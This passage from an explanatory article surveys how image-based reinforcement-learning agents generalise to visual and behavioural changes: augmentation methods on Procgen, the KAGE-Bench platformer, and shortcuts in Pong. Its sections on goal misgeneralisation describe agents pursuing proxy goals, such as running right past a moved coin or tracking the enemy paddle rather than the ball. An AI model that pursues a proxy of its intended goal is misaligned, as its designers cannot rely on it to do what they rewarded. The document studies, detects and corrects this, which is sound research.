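G_π is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the policy gives the same action probabilities for both images. Training maximises J_DrAC. The weight of 0.1 worked best among the values the researchers tried.

Suppose the same policy's value estimate is 7.0 for the original image and 6.5 for the recoloured one. Then G_π = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193, and G_V = 0.5² = 0.25, so the penalty is 0.1 × (0.193 + 0.25) ≈ 0.044. If training raises the probability of jumping on the recoloured image to 0.7 and the value estimate to 6.8, G_π drops to about 0.026 and G_V to 0.04, and the penalty falls to about 0.007. DrAC holds the outputs for the original image fixed when computing the gradient of the penalties,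 so training moves the response to the recoloured image towards the original response.

The distortion hurt performance when Raileanu and colleagues altered images from Chaser, Miner and StarPilot with greyscale and random convolution. Compared with agents trained without augmentation, agents trained the simple way did much worse, while DrAC agents did as well or better.

### Which alterations help in which games

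Across all 16 Procgen games, the researchers trained agents on 200 easy levels and tested them on new ones. The table gives their scores as a percentage of what plain PPO scored on the same game:

| Training method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without augmentation | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Simple augmentation, best alteration for each game | 131.3 | 114.2 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 138.1 | 118.5 |
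| DrAC, cropping in every game | 132.7 | 114.0 |
| DrAC, alteration picked at random for each update | 103.4 | 102.4 |
| DrAC, alteration chosen automatically | 139.7 | 118.5 |

The researchers picked the best alteration for each game by its results on the test levels, which inflates the results in those two rows. The automatic version avoids this. Before each update, it scores every alteration by the agent's recent training results with that alteration, plus a bonus for alterations it has rarely tried, and uses the one with the highest total.

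The gain averaged 40% across games, but the median was only 18.5%. With automatic selection, the score rose from 4.0 to 9.7 in BigFish and from 5.0 to 8.9 in Plunder, but stayed at 8.5 in CoinRun. DrAC's lead over simple augmentation is small when both use the best alteration, and in StarPilot simple augmentation scored higher, at 33.4 against 29.5. The correction seems to matter most for alterations that greatly change the network's outputs.

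The best alteration varied from game to game:

| Alteration | Games in which it worked best |
|---|---|
| Cropping | BigFish, Chaser, Dodgeball, FruitBot, Heist, Leaper, Maze, Plunder, StarPilot |
| Random colour changes | Climber, Miner, Ninja |
| Random convolution | CoinRun, Jumper |
| Mirroring | BossFight |
| Rotation | CaveFlyer |

Cropping was the most useful alteration in nine of the sixteen games, including Heist and Plunder, where colour carries information. It moves the picture slightly without redrawing anything, so it does nothing to prepare the agent for a repainted character. Its success makes sense because Procgen's test levels use familiar artwork in new arrangements. Some of the other results are harder to predict. Ninja and Jumper are similar platform games, but agents did best with different alterations in each, and in BossFight DrAC scored 7.5 even with the best alteration,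 against 7.7 for plain PPO.

Raileanu and colleagues tested whether their agents had become less sensitive to appearance. They replaced the background of a training image with one from another Procgen game and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.25 for plain PPO, 0.19 with simple augmentation and 0.16 for DrAC with automatic selection, so the agents trained with augmentation were less sensitive to the background but still affected by it.

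### Representations that discard appearance

DrAC compares the network's final outputs. Other methods work on the representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image before choosing an action. The better of the two random-convolution agents in *Network Randomization* had an extra loss that penalised differences between the representations of the original and altered images. This loss raised the result only from 76.7% to 78.1%, so most of the benefit came from the altered images themselves.

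Matching representations matters more for an agent that plans ahead. Such an agent encodes the current image as a representation z. A second network, d, predicts the next representation from z and an action, and the agent compares possible plans by running d forward several times. If an unfamiliar background distorts z, the first prediction is inaccurate, and each later prediction builds on that error.

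Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, train such agents to make consistent predictions. Half the images in each batch get only a small random shift. The other half also get a strong alteration, in which the program overlays a different picture. The main loss is

‖d(z, a) − z′‖²

where z encodes the current image, with or without the overlay, and z′ encodes the next image with only a small shift. To keep this loss low, d has to predict the same future whether or not there was an overlay. Another loss pulls the encodings of the shifted and overlaid versions of the same image together, because the main loss alone can make the encoder drift.

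Park and colleagues tested VIGOR on control tasks, not games, so their results don't show how agents cope with a redrawn enemy. The agents balanced a pole, made simulated bodies walk, or moved a robot arm, with backgrounds, lighting and camera positions they had not seen in training. On the body-control tasks the average score was 777.6, against 752.0 for the next best method and 599.1 for the same planner without VIGOR. On the robot-arm tasks the three figures were 131.8, 91.8 and 40.2. Applying the strong alteration to the whole batch cut the average score on the body-control tasks to 48% of VIGOR's, so the unaltered half matters.

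Two other methods do have results on Procgen. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) states that many ways of removing information from a representation are unreliable on unseen levels. It reports a significant improvement from a policy that learns which relations between parts of the game state it can ignore. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler policies. After training on 500 hard levels, agents with the penalty scored higher on new levels of Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and learned faster in Jumper.

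A preference for simple rules is useful as long as the simplest rule that fits the training levels is also the right one, which is not the case in CoinRun.

### The coin that was always at the end

Every ordinary CoinRun level has its coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

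The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the changed game but uses them to pursue something other than what the designers rewarded. The Doom agents, by contrast, stood still or fired at random. In CoinRun, the agent learned to go right, which earned exactly as much in training as going to the coin and is probably easier to learn.

The agents might instead have learned to head for the wall next to the coin. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, so the policy followed a direction. The critic in the same agent gave its highest value estimates just before the wall. Like the policy, it depended little on the coin, and whether one was visible made no significant difference to its estimates.

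No alteration of the training images can fix this. After recolouring, cropping or masking, the coin is still at the right-hand end of the level in the game itself, and an agent that always goes right still collects it. DrAC's policy penalty doesn't help either, because a policy that goes right whatever the image looks like responds identically to the original and altered versions, so its penalty is zero. Pasting a picture of a coin elsewhere in the image would make things worse, because the game gives no reward there and the agent would learn to ignore coins. Even mirroring the images and the controls together would leave the coin at the end of the level. The training levels contain no case in which going right and going to the coin require different actions, and adding one requires changing the game itself.

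### Moving the coin in training

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably in the test, and higher percentages helped further. With 100,000 levels, 2% is still about 2,000 levels in which an agent can lose its reward by running past the coin.

In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents coped with coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level. That result may not carry over to other games. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agents still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers had to spread the cheese over quite a large region during training before the agents stopped using location as a cue.

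It is also hard to predict which cue an agent will follow. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did. The same colour change to a game character could therefore be harmless to one agent and ruin another's performance.

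Brown and Young also trained some agents on one object and then on another. The preference from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, the order of training could significantly change the result. An agent that has already learned to run right may therefore need training on more than a few levels with moved coins to change its habit, although nobody has tested this in CoinRun.

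### Later remedies

If designers don't know which shortcut an agent has learned, they don't know what to move in the training levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to find the ambiguity in *CoinRun*'s reward automatically, using a proprietary method called ACE. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, then collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. From the differences between the two sets of levels, ACE produced two candidate rules for the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at an example of each and chose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen rule as its reward.

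On 50,000 test levels, the ACE agent collected the coin 71.7% of the time. An ordinary agent collected it 59.1% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it aimed for the coin, since a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got 55.5%. When no human chose between the two rules, an agent that tried to satisfy both reached 65.4%. ACE still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and it had practised on levels with moved coins, so this was not a zero-shot evaluation.

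*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) changes how training selects levels. It defines an agent's regret on a level as the best possible score minus the agent's score. Ordinary training aims to maximise the average score over a fixed mix of levels, whereas minimax-regret training aims to minimise the agent's regret on whichever mix of levels makes that regret largest.

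Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that the coin is out of place in 1% of levels, and that training gets within 0.02 of the best possible result. A policy that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may well settle on it. Under minimax regret, a second program, the adversary, picks the training levels on which the agent's regret is highest, meaning those where its score falls furthest below the best possible score. It would keep picking levels with moved coins. If running to the end loses 0.4 on those levels, the policy is far outside the 0.02 margin, and training has to continue until the agent goes for the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can settle on the wrong goal if the levels that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough, but that a policy close to the minimax-regret optimum cannot pursue the wrong goal.

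Their experiments used three small grid mazes rather than CoinRun, and the agents received a grid of symbols instead of a screen image. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training failed unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded when that share was 1%, and some succeeded at lower rates. The strongest version worked in all three mazes at every rate tested above zero, down to 0.001%, but it required the exact best possible score, which a designer would rarely know. Without it, the method must estimate regret from the best score the agent has achieved so far. In a maze with keys and chests, where the agent seldom achieved a high score by chance, those estimates misled the adversary so badly that one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

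The adversary can't improve training by picking levels more cleverly if the generator always puts the cheese in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore let the adversary edit levels. When its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, training could produce the right behaviour even though the cheese was in the corner in every original level.

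## A test platformer that changes one visual feature at a time

CoinRun's generator varies the layout and artwork of its levels together, so when an agent scores lower on new levels, we can't tell how much of the drop the artwork caused. Cherepanov and colleagues built KAGE-Bench to separate such causes. The rules of its platform game never change, and in each of its 34 comparisons, only one visual feature differs between training and testing, such as the colour of the ground or the look of the player's character.

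### The game

The character runs to the right over ground that rises and falls in steps, and has to jump where it rises. The agent sees one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and can press left, right and jump in any combination. Every episode lasts 500 steps, because nothing in the game can kill the character. With the default settings, the agent

- gains 0.2 points for each pixel of new ground,
- loses 0.1 points per step,
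- loses 5 points for each step in which the character doesn't move sideways,
- loses 10 points for each step in which it presses jump.

A perfect run covers about 500 pixels, and an episode succeeds if the character covers at least 490. A character that gets stuck for more than about ten steps therefore fails.

Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents with a small convolutional network for 25 million steps, with ten runs for each of 34 comparisons. At regular intervals, about five times per run judging by their settings, they tested the current policy for 128 episodes in both the training version and the changed version. The 340 runs took about 500 hours of GPU time. The researchers chose the 34 comparisons after trying many visual settings, and included both mild and severe changes.

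### Why a visual shift amounts to a change of policy

The theorem that a visual shift can hurt a pixel policy only through its actions starts from two probabilities. Let O(o|s) be the probability that the renderer shows image o when the game is in hidden state s, and let π(a|o) be the probability that the agent takes action a when it sees o. Anyone who watched the game's memory instead of the screen would see the agent take action a in state s with probability

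π_O(a|s) = sum over o of π(a|o) × O(o|s)

The network and the renderer together thus define a policy over hidden states. Write J for the expected total reward, O for the training renderer and O′ for the test renderer. Then

J(π, O) − J(π, O′) = J(π_O) − J(π_O′)

On the left is the generalisation gap of one network under two renderers. On the right is the difference between two policies in the same game, with no images involved. The proof takes three steps:

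1. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability π_O(a|s), once you average over the images it might see there.
2. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so an image can influence the game only through the action.
3. The pixel policy and π_O therefore start from the same states, choose actions with the same probabilities and move by the same rules. Every sequence of states and actions is equally likely under both, and so reward, distance and success have the same averages.

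A made-up game with three states shows the calculation. The character must run from open ground to a step, then jump from the step to the finish. The wrong button wastes a move, and the agent has only two moves, so it must get both right. Every image is clear in training, but in the test there is a 30% chance on each move that a flickering light falls across the image. The network often fails to recognize the step under that light.

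| Hidden state | Right action | Chance of it, clear image | Chance of it, lit image | Average in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | Run | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87 |
| Step ahead | Jump | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 |
| Finish | None | – | – | – |

The numbers in the second row come from a one-state illustration by Cherepanov and colleagues. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in training and 0.87 × 0.69 ≈ 0.60 in the test. A player who saw no screen but knew the hidden state, and chose the right action with probabilities 0.87 and 0.69, would also succeed with probability 0.60. If only the response to the step had changed, success would have dropped to 0.9 × 0.69 ≈ 0.62, so nearly all of the gap comes from that one state.

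The averaged policy can give the wrong success rate when a visual feature stays fixed for a whole episode. If the light were on throughout 30% of episodes and off in the rest, the agent would succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.615, which differs slightly from the averaged policy's success rate. KAGE-Bench normally picks one background per episode, so in tests with several backgrounds the theorem applies to each one separately, and the results have to be averaged afterwards. The theorem also assumes a policy without memory. KAGE-Bench's agents meet this condition because they see one image at a time, but for an agent that stacks four frames, the state would have to include the earlier frames.

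So different rules or rewards can't explain a drop in performance on KAGE-Bench, but information missing from the new images still can. The theorem doesn't show how much of the drop comes from this missing information.

### Falls in success by group

Cherepanov and colleagues sort the 34 comparisons into six groups:

| What changed | Comparisons | Success, training version | Success, changed version | Fall in success | Fall in distance |
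|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole image | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Colour of the ground (layout) | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distractors | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| The agent's own appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |

These are relative falls, so the 21.1% in the last row corresponds to 16 percentage points.

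Filters reduced success the most, but they ranked third for lost distance, well behind backgrounds. Under a filter, the agents mostly kept running but lost just enough time to miss the 490-pixel mark. In front of an unfamiliar background, many of them barely advanced. Backgrounds also reduced reward the most, by an average of 691 points, compared with 448 for filters. Only changes to the agent's own appearance held the same rank on all three measures, doing the least harm to success, distance and reward.

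The ranking also depends on how strong the researchers made each change, and there is no common scale for comparing a filter with a costume. The contrast filter multiplies each colour value's distance from mid-grey by 128, which pushes almost every value to its minimum or maximum. The hue filter rotates all colours by 180 degrees, the largest shift possible, and turns cyan into red. This filter cut success by 98.8%, while changing only the ground from cyan to red cut it by 62.8%. The gentlest filter, which makes the image three times as coarse, cut success by 34.3%, about as much as the worst change to the character.

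Cherepanov and colleagues warn that other agents may produce a different order, and results from real robots suggest the same. *Mask World Model* (2026) reports tests of a robot policy under new lighting, with recoloured objects and on an unfamiliar tablecloth. The robot succeeded 56.3% of the time under new lighting and 42.5% with recoloured objects. The average over all three changes was 42.1%, which implies about 27.5% for the tablecloth. In these tests, a new background therefore did much more harm than new lighting.

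### What the agent saw behind the ground in training

The background group's average fall of 53.3% describes hardly any of its ten comparisons. The five groups of agents that trained on a black background lost between 92.2% and 99.0% of their success. The other five lost at most 18.8%. These are half of the comparisons:

| Training background | Test background | Success, training version | Success, changed version | Fall |
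|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 90% | 7% | 92.2% |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 90% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 80% | 65% | 18.8% |
| One image | Another image | 94% | 85% | 9.6% |
| Three images | Another image | 77% | 78% | −1.3% |

Training with three plain background colours removed most of the gap, and training with three background images removed all of it. Even one image worked far better than black. This is probably because an image contains many colours and edges and, by default, scrolls at half the speed of the camera, so the same piece of ground appears in front of many different patches of the image. A network trained only on black backgrounds can treat anything that isn't black as ground. Cherepanov and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Training on plain artwork doesn't always lead to failure, since Serafim and colleagues'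 Flat agent coped with textured walls in Doom after training only with plain ones.

The difference between training with one image and training with three is much clearer in reward than in success rates. When the character was a skeleton, agents that trained with one image succeeded in 97% of episodes with that image and 89% with a new one. Their average return, the total reward per episode, fell from −16 to −184, a drop equal to the penalty for about 17 extra jumps, so they usually still finished but played much less efficiently. The average return of agents that trained with three images fell only from −26 to −35. Each test used just one new image, so the result doesn't guarantee that three images are enough for all scenery.

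The researchers also gave agents trained on black a growing mixture of colours, starting with black and white, then adding red, and so on up to five colours. Success fell with every colour they added, but this is no evidence that more colourful scenes are harder. Cherepanov and colleagues point out in the later version of their paper that each episode has only one of these colours, and that each colour appears equally often. An agent that always succeeded on black and always failed on the other colours would therefore score 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

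### Look-alikes

Distractors are extra figures that can't touch the character or affect the score. Their effect ranged from nothing to almost complete failure:

| Character | Distractors added in the test | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | Various figures standing in the level | 0.0% |
| Skeleton | Skeletons standing in the level | 1.4% |
| Skeleton | Various figures that move with the camera | 14.4% |
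| Skeleton | Skeletons that move with the camera | 31.4% |
| Teal circle | Indigo circles | 42.4% |
| Teal circle | Seven teal circles | 92.0% |

Among the figures that stayed on screen, those that more closely resembled the character reduced success more. Seven exact copies cut success from 75% to 6%. In a separate test with 0 to 11 copies, success fell as the number of copies rose.

The first two rows are weaker evidence that standing figures are harmless, because on average fewer than one figure would be in view at a time. By default, the game scatters 5 to 20 of them over a level 2,048 pixels long, and the screen is 128 pixels wide.

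Part of the loss with exact copies may be unavoidable for these agents. A person would press a button and watch which circle responded, but a policy that sees one image at a time can't do that. It could still look for the circle that touches the ground or the one in the character's usual place on the screen. Another training method, described below, reached 34% in the same test, so at least that score was possible.

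### Is a redrawn character a mild change?

In a summary for general readers, Cherepanov and colleagues write that changing the character's look "barely matters". The five comparisons behind this statement are less reassuring:

| Character in training | Character in the test | Success, training version | Success, changed version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | Clown | 60% | 55% | 8.3% |
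| Teal circle | Pink circle | 99% | 85% | 14.1% |
| Teal circle | Skeleton | 70% | 55% | 21.4% |
| Teal circle | Teal line | 70% | 49% | 30.0% |
| Teal circle | Pink line | 80% | 55% | 31.3% |

A new shape hurt performance about twice as much as a new colour, and changing the colour as well as the shape added almost nothing. Each row here comes from a separate set of only ten runs, but Brown and Young's maze agents also depended more on shape than on colour. Losing 30% of an agent's successes is a small effect compared with that of the filters, but it would still matter to a developer who changed a character's outline.

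The 70% success rate in training is an average over ten runs, and the reported spread between them is what you would get if seven learned the game almost perfectly and three never learned it. The failed runs add little to either the training or the test average, so the relative fall fairly describes the runs that did learn. On this reading, only about six of the ten skeleton agents learned to play, and they succeeded in roughly nine out of ten episodes as clowns.

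The scoring method makes every gap look smaller. For each run, Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the highest success rate reached at any point in training, separately for the training version and the changed version. They wanted to measure how well an agent could transfer at its best, since performance in the changed version goes up and down during training. But a developer who can't see the changed version in advance can't pick the moment when the agent handles it best. If the developer keeps the network with the best training score, its score in the changed version can't be higher than the recorded maximum, so its gap is at least as large as the reported one. The two maxima may also come from different moments, in which case the reported gap doesn't describe a single policy, although the theorem requires one that does.

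Success is also easier than it appears. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a blind policy that always holds down right and jump, and it succeeded in 59% of episodes. It never looks at the screen, so visual changes can't affect it and its generalisation gap is zero. In five of the six groups, it beat the trained agents' average success in the changed version. In the sixth, which covers the agent's own appearance, the trained agents reached only 60%.

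The blind policy still played badly, with an average return of −5,000, because 500 steps of jumping carry a penalty of 5,000 points. The trained agents averaged −409 with a redrawn character, compared with −293 in their own version. They were clearly still choosing when to jump, and the extra loss of 116 points matches the penalty for about a dozen unnecessary jumps. A success rate of 60% alone would not have distinguished the two kinds of play, so the researchers considered success together with return.

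With the default penalties, the blind policy's return of −5,000 implies that the character stood still for about ten of its 500 steps on average, which puts it right at the 490-pixel success threshold. Small delays can therefore turn many successes into failures, which is probably why some changes cut distance by 4% but success by more than 60%.

The main limit on the claim is that the redrawn character is the player's own, which the agent doesn't have to find, aim at or avoid. The character usually stands on the ground and the camera follows it, so the agent can work out much of its position from the rest of the picture. It could time its jumps largely by the shape of the ground ahead. In Doom, by contrast, the agent had to aim at the redrawn monster. KAGE-Bench has no enemies, so it provides no evidence that redrawing one would be harmless.

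The look-alikes show that the agents responded to the character's appearance, since seven extra teal circles would have done little harm if the network had ignored them. Turning the circle pink may have done less harm because it only removed a cue the agent can partly do without, while the extra teal circles put that cue in seven wrong places. Removing the character from the image altogether would help test this explanation.

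### Masking and recolouring

Cherepanov and colleagues then tried data augmentation on eight of the hardest comparisons. Their first version added cutout, which masks the image with randomly coloured rectangles, to PPO. All of these agents learned the training version, with success rates of 100%. The results in the changed versions were mixed:

| Change in the test | Success, plain PPO | Success, with masking | Fall, plain PPO | Fall, with masking |
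|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven look-alikes | 6% | 34% | 92.0% | 66.0% |
| Four lights | 4% | 23% | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Maximum brightness | 4% | 16% | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| Bright light in the centre | 1% | 11% | 98.3% | 89.0% |
| Hue rotated by 180 degrees | 1% | 3% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Ground red instead of cyan | 32% | 4% | 62.8% | 96.0% |

In the other two comparisons, which involved new backgrounds, masking raised the average return from −1,979 to −304 when the background changed from black to random noise, and from −1,489 to −261 when it changed from black to purple. Masking improved results in seven of the eight comparisons, but in the six listed above, the agents still succeeded much less often than the blind policy.

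The exception is the red ground, where masking made the agents far worse. The coloured rectangles may have taught the network to ignore patches of unfamiliar colour, since in training such patches were always masks. The network would then ignore red ground too. The researchers don't explain this result, and only tests with more ground colours would show whether it is general. It does show that augmentation can strengthen a shortcut, in this case a dependence on cyan.

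### Why shifting the image failed

Four other methods failed to learn the game, succeeding in only about 1% of episodes even in the training version. One was PPO with random cropping, which cuts out part of each image and enlarges it to full size. The other three, CURL, DrQ and SVEA, train on stored steps of play and alter the images in various ways. CURL, for instance, trains the network to match altered versions of the same image.

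Cherepanov and colleagues blame the loss of position information. To time a jump, the agent has to judge the character's distance from the next step, and enlarging part of the image changes that distance on the screen. A step 10 pixels away appears 12.5 pixels away after enlargement by a quarter, so the agent can't tell from one image whether to jump now or a little later. Sometimes the crop also cuts the character out of the picture. PPO did learn with masking, which leaves everything in its place.

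That comparison supports the explanation for PPO, where the two versions differ only in how they alter the images, but it doesn't rule out a second cause. Raileanu and colleagues found that the simple way of adding augmentation to PPO distorts its updates when an alteration strongly changes the network's outputs, and a crop that moves every object may well do that.

The evidence for CURL, DrQ and SVEA is weaker. They use different learning algorithms from PPO, and the researchers connected existing implementations to the game through an adapter. The researchers report no runs of these algorithms with the alterations switched off, so the failures could come from the algorithms or their settings. Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, note that augmentation can destabilise training that is already difficult. They propose a method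 that needs no altered images, which learns a representation that keeps different features of the image separate and combines it with a form of memory. The KAGE-Bench results don't include this method.

The failures don't mean that cropping is unsuitable for platform games in general. Raileanu and colleagues also used cropping in CoinRun, but their crops shifted the picture without enlarging it, so the distance between the character and an obstacle stayed the same. Cherepanov and colleagues didn't try DrAC, which might let an agent learn exact distances from the original images while its penalty makes the agent less sensitive to the alterations.

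Even if cropping had worked, it might not have helped much against new colours or lighting. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods on simulated robot-arm tasks with new backgrounds, moving lights and a recoloured arm. CURL and DrQ still lost much of their performance in every changed version, including the easiest, where only the background was new.

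## Pong, Pac-Man and Amidar: enemies that move differently

Researchers have tested whether trained agents still play Pong, Amidar and Pac-Man well after changing how the opponents move. KAGE-Bench, by contrast, has no enemies, and the monster in Serafim and colleagues' Doom room never moved.

### A paddle that gives away the ball

In Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball, and scores when the other player misses. The computer's paddle is scripted to follow the ball's height with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let a random player play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the computer's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between the two heights was 99.6%, where 100% would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

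An agent can therefore return the ball by moving level with either the ball or the enemy's paddle. Both rules put its paddle in nearly the same place at any moment, so they earn nearly the same reward. As with the coin at the end of every CoinRun level, ordinary play almost never shows whether the agent has learned the right rule or the shortcut, which here is following the enemy's paddle. The shortcut may even be easier to learn. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the enemy's paddle is the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

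To tell the two rules apart, they made the enemy invisible while it went on playing. This is a visual shift, and an agent that followed the ball could have played as before. But PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong dropped to about the level of random play, and DQN agents dropped by a similar amount.

### Freezing the enemy

The shortcut also fails if the enemy stays visible but moves differently. In ordinary Pong, the enemy keeps following the ball as the ball travels towards the agent. A "lazy enemy" stands still after returning the ball and only moves again once the agent has hit it back. This behaviour shift shouldn't make the game harder, because the enemy starts moving later on each return.

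Atari's games don't come with open source code, so Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, made the lazy enemy by writing to the game's memory during play. Two numbered memory cells, 21 and 50, contain the enemy's position. Writing to cell 50 achieves nothing, because the game ignores the new value and replaces it at the next step. Writing to cell 21 does move the paddle. At each step, the modified game works like this:

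1. It compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier to find out which way the ball is moving.
2. If the ball is moving towards the agent, it resets the enemy's position to where the enemy was when it hit the ball.
3. If the ball is moving towards the enemy, it leaves the memory alone, and the enemy follows the ball as usual.

Scores run from −21 to 21, and the PPO scores are averages over three training runs.

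| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO, trained against the lazy enemy | – | 18.1 |
| People, after practising ordinary Pong | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | – | −20.1 |

Added difficulty can't explain the 28.6-point generalisation gap, because PPO reached 18.1 when it trained against the lazy enemy. That agent can't have relied much on the shortcut, since the lazy enemy's height doesn't track the ball as it approaches. The human players were weak, but the change made little difference to them.

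The agent trained on ordinary Pong still did better than random play. Its score was about a fifth of the way from random play to the agent trained against the lazy enemy, a gap of 38.2 points. One possible reason is that the agent follows the enemy's paddle. The lazy enemy stays where it hit the ball while the ball crosses the screen, so following its paddle would work for flat shots but fail for angled ones. Nobody has tested this explanation.

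### Why importance maps missed the shortcut

Researchers often use an importance map, also called a saliency map, to check what an agent relies on. The map colours the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. One common method blurs or masks a small region, runs the network again, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image.

For the Pong agents, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. But the maps show only how large an effect each region has, not how the network uses it. The highlights could come from an agent that tracks the ball and aims past the enemy, which is a reasonable interpretation, or from one that positions itself based on the enemy's paddle and uses the ball only for small corrections.

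Masking also creates images that the game would never draw, so the output may change simply because the image is strange. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) raise this objection in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed 11 papers in which researchers had used importance maps to make 46 claims about agents. Only 3 of those claims had further experimental support.

They then tested several such claims by changing the game's state and letting the game draw the new image:

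- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The maps highlighted a gap in the wall, as if the agent were aiming for it. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on where the gap was, so the gap alone didn't explain it.
- In Amidar, a maze game, enemies near the player seemed to light up more, as if the agent were watching out for them. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship with distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.
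- The maps for Amidar also highlighted the score display. The researchers altered the displayed number in four ways, which lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, but the highlighting followed much the same pattern each time.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that importance maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. In Pong, the maps correctly marked the enemy's paddle as important, but only the test with an invisible enemy showed that the agents couldn't play without it.

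### Making the agent's reasons readable

Delfosse and colleagues had found the shortcut by building agents whose decisions a person can read. They call them SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot uses an object-centric representation, which describes the screen as a list of objects with properties such as position and size. It chooses an action in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists what is on the screen. In Pong the list includes the player's paddle, the enemy's paddle and the ball, each with its current position, previous position, size and colour.
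2. A set of fixed functions calculates relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them.
3. A decision tree chooses the action through a series of comparisons, such as whether a certain distance is greater than 15 pixels.

Decision trees are hard to train directly with reinforcement learning, so the researchers first used PPO to train a small neural network to choose actions from the objects and relations. They then used the VIPER algorithm to turn that network into a tree. The "bottlenecks" are the lists of objects and relations. The tree never receives the image, so it can only use named quantities.

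The researchers traced the tree's decision at one moment in Pong and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This seemed a strange way to play, so they examined the enemy's movements and found that it follows the ball closely.

An object list doesn't prevent shortcuts. SCoBots with the enemy on their list did about as badly as the pixel policies when the enemy became invisible. But the list lets a person find their dependence on the enemy and remove it.

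### Taking the enemy off the list

To remove it, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the enemy from the object list, so that training could produce only policies that ignored it. These are the scores in ordinary Pong:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO with a pixel policy | 16.4 |
| SCoBot with the enemy on its list | 17.2 |
| SCoBot without the enemy | 17.5 |

The differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so losing sight of the enemy did not measurably hurt the agent's performance. It could win with steep shots that the enemy had trouble reaching from any position. The SCoBot without the enemy on its list could also play when the enemy was invisible, because its policy never received the enemy as input and hiding it changed nothing.

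The person has to judge correctly what to remove from the agent's input, since a Pac-Man agent that received no information about the ghosts would run into them. The person also has to notice the problem, which is easier in a game with three moving objects than in one with dozens.

Changing the reward also worked. Delfosse and colleagues gave some agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle near the ball's height, and those agents didn't depend on the enemy even though it stayed on their list. The extra reward also made early learning faster. A beginner hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with about every 2,230 for random play.

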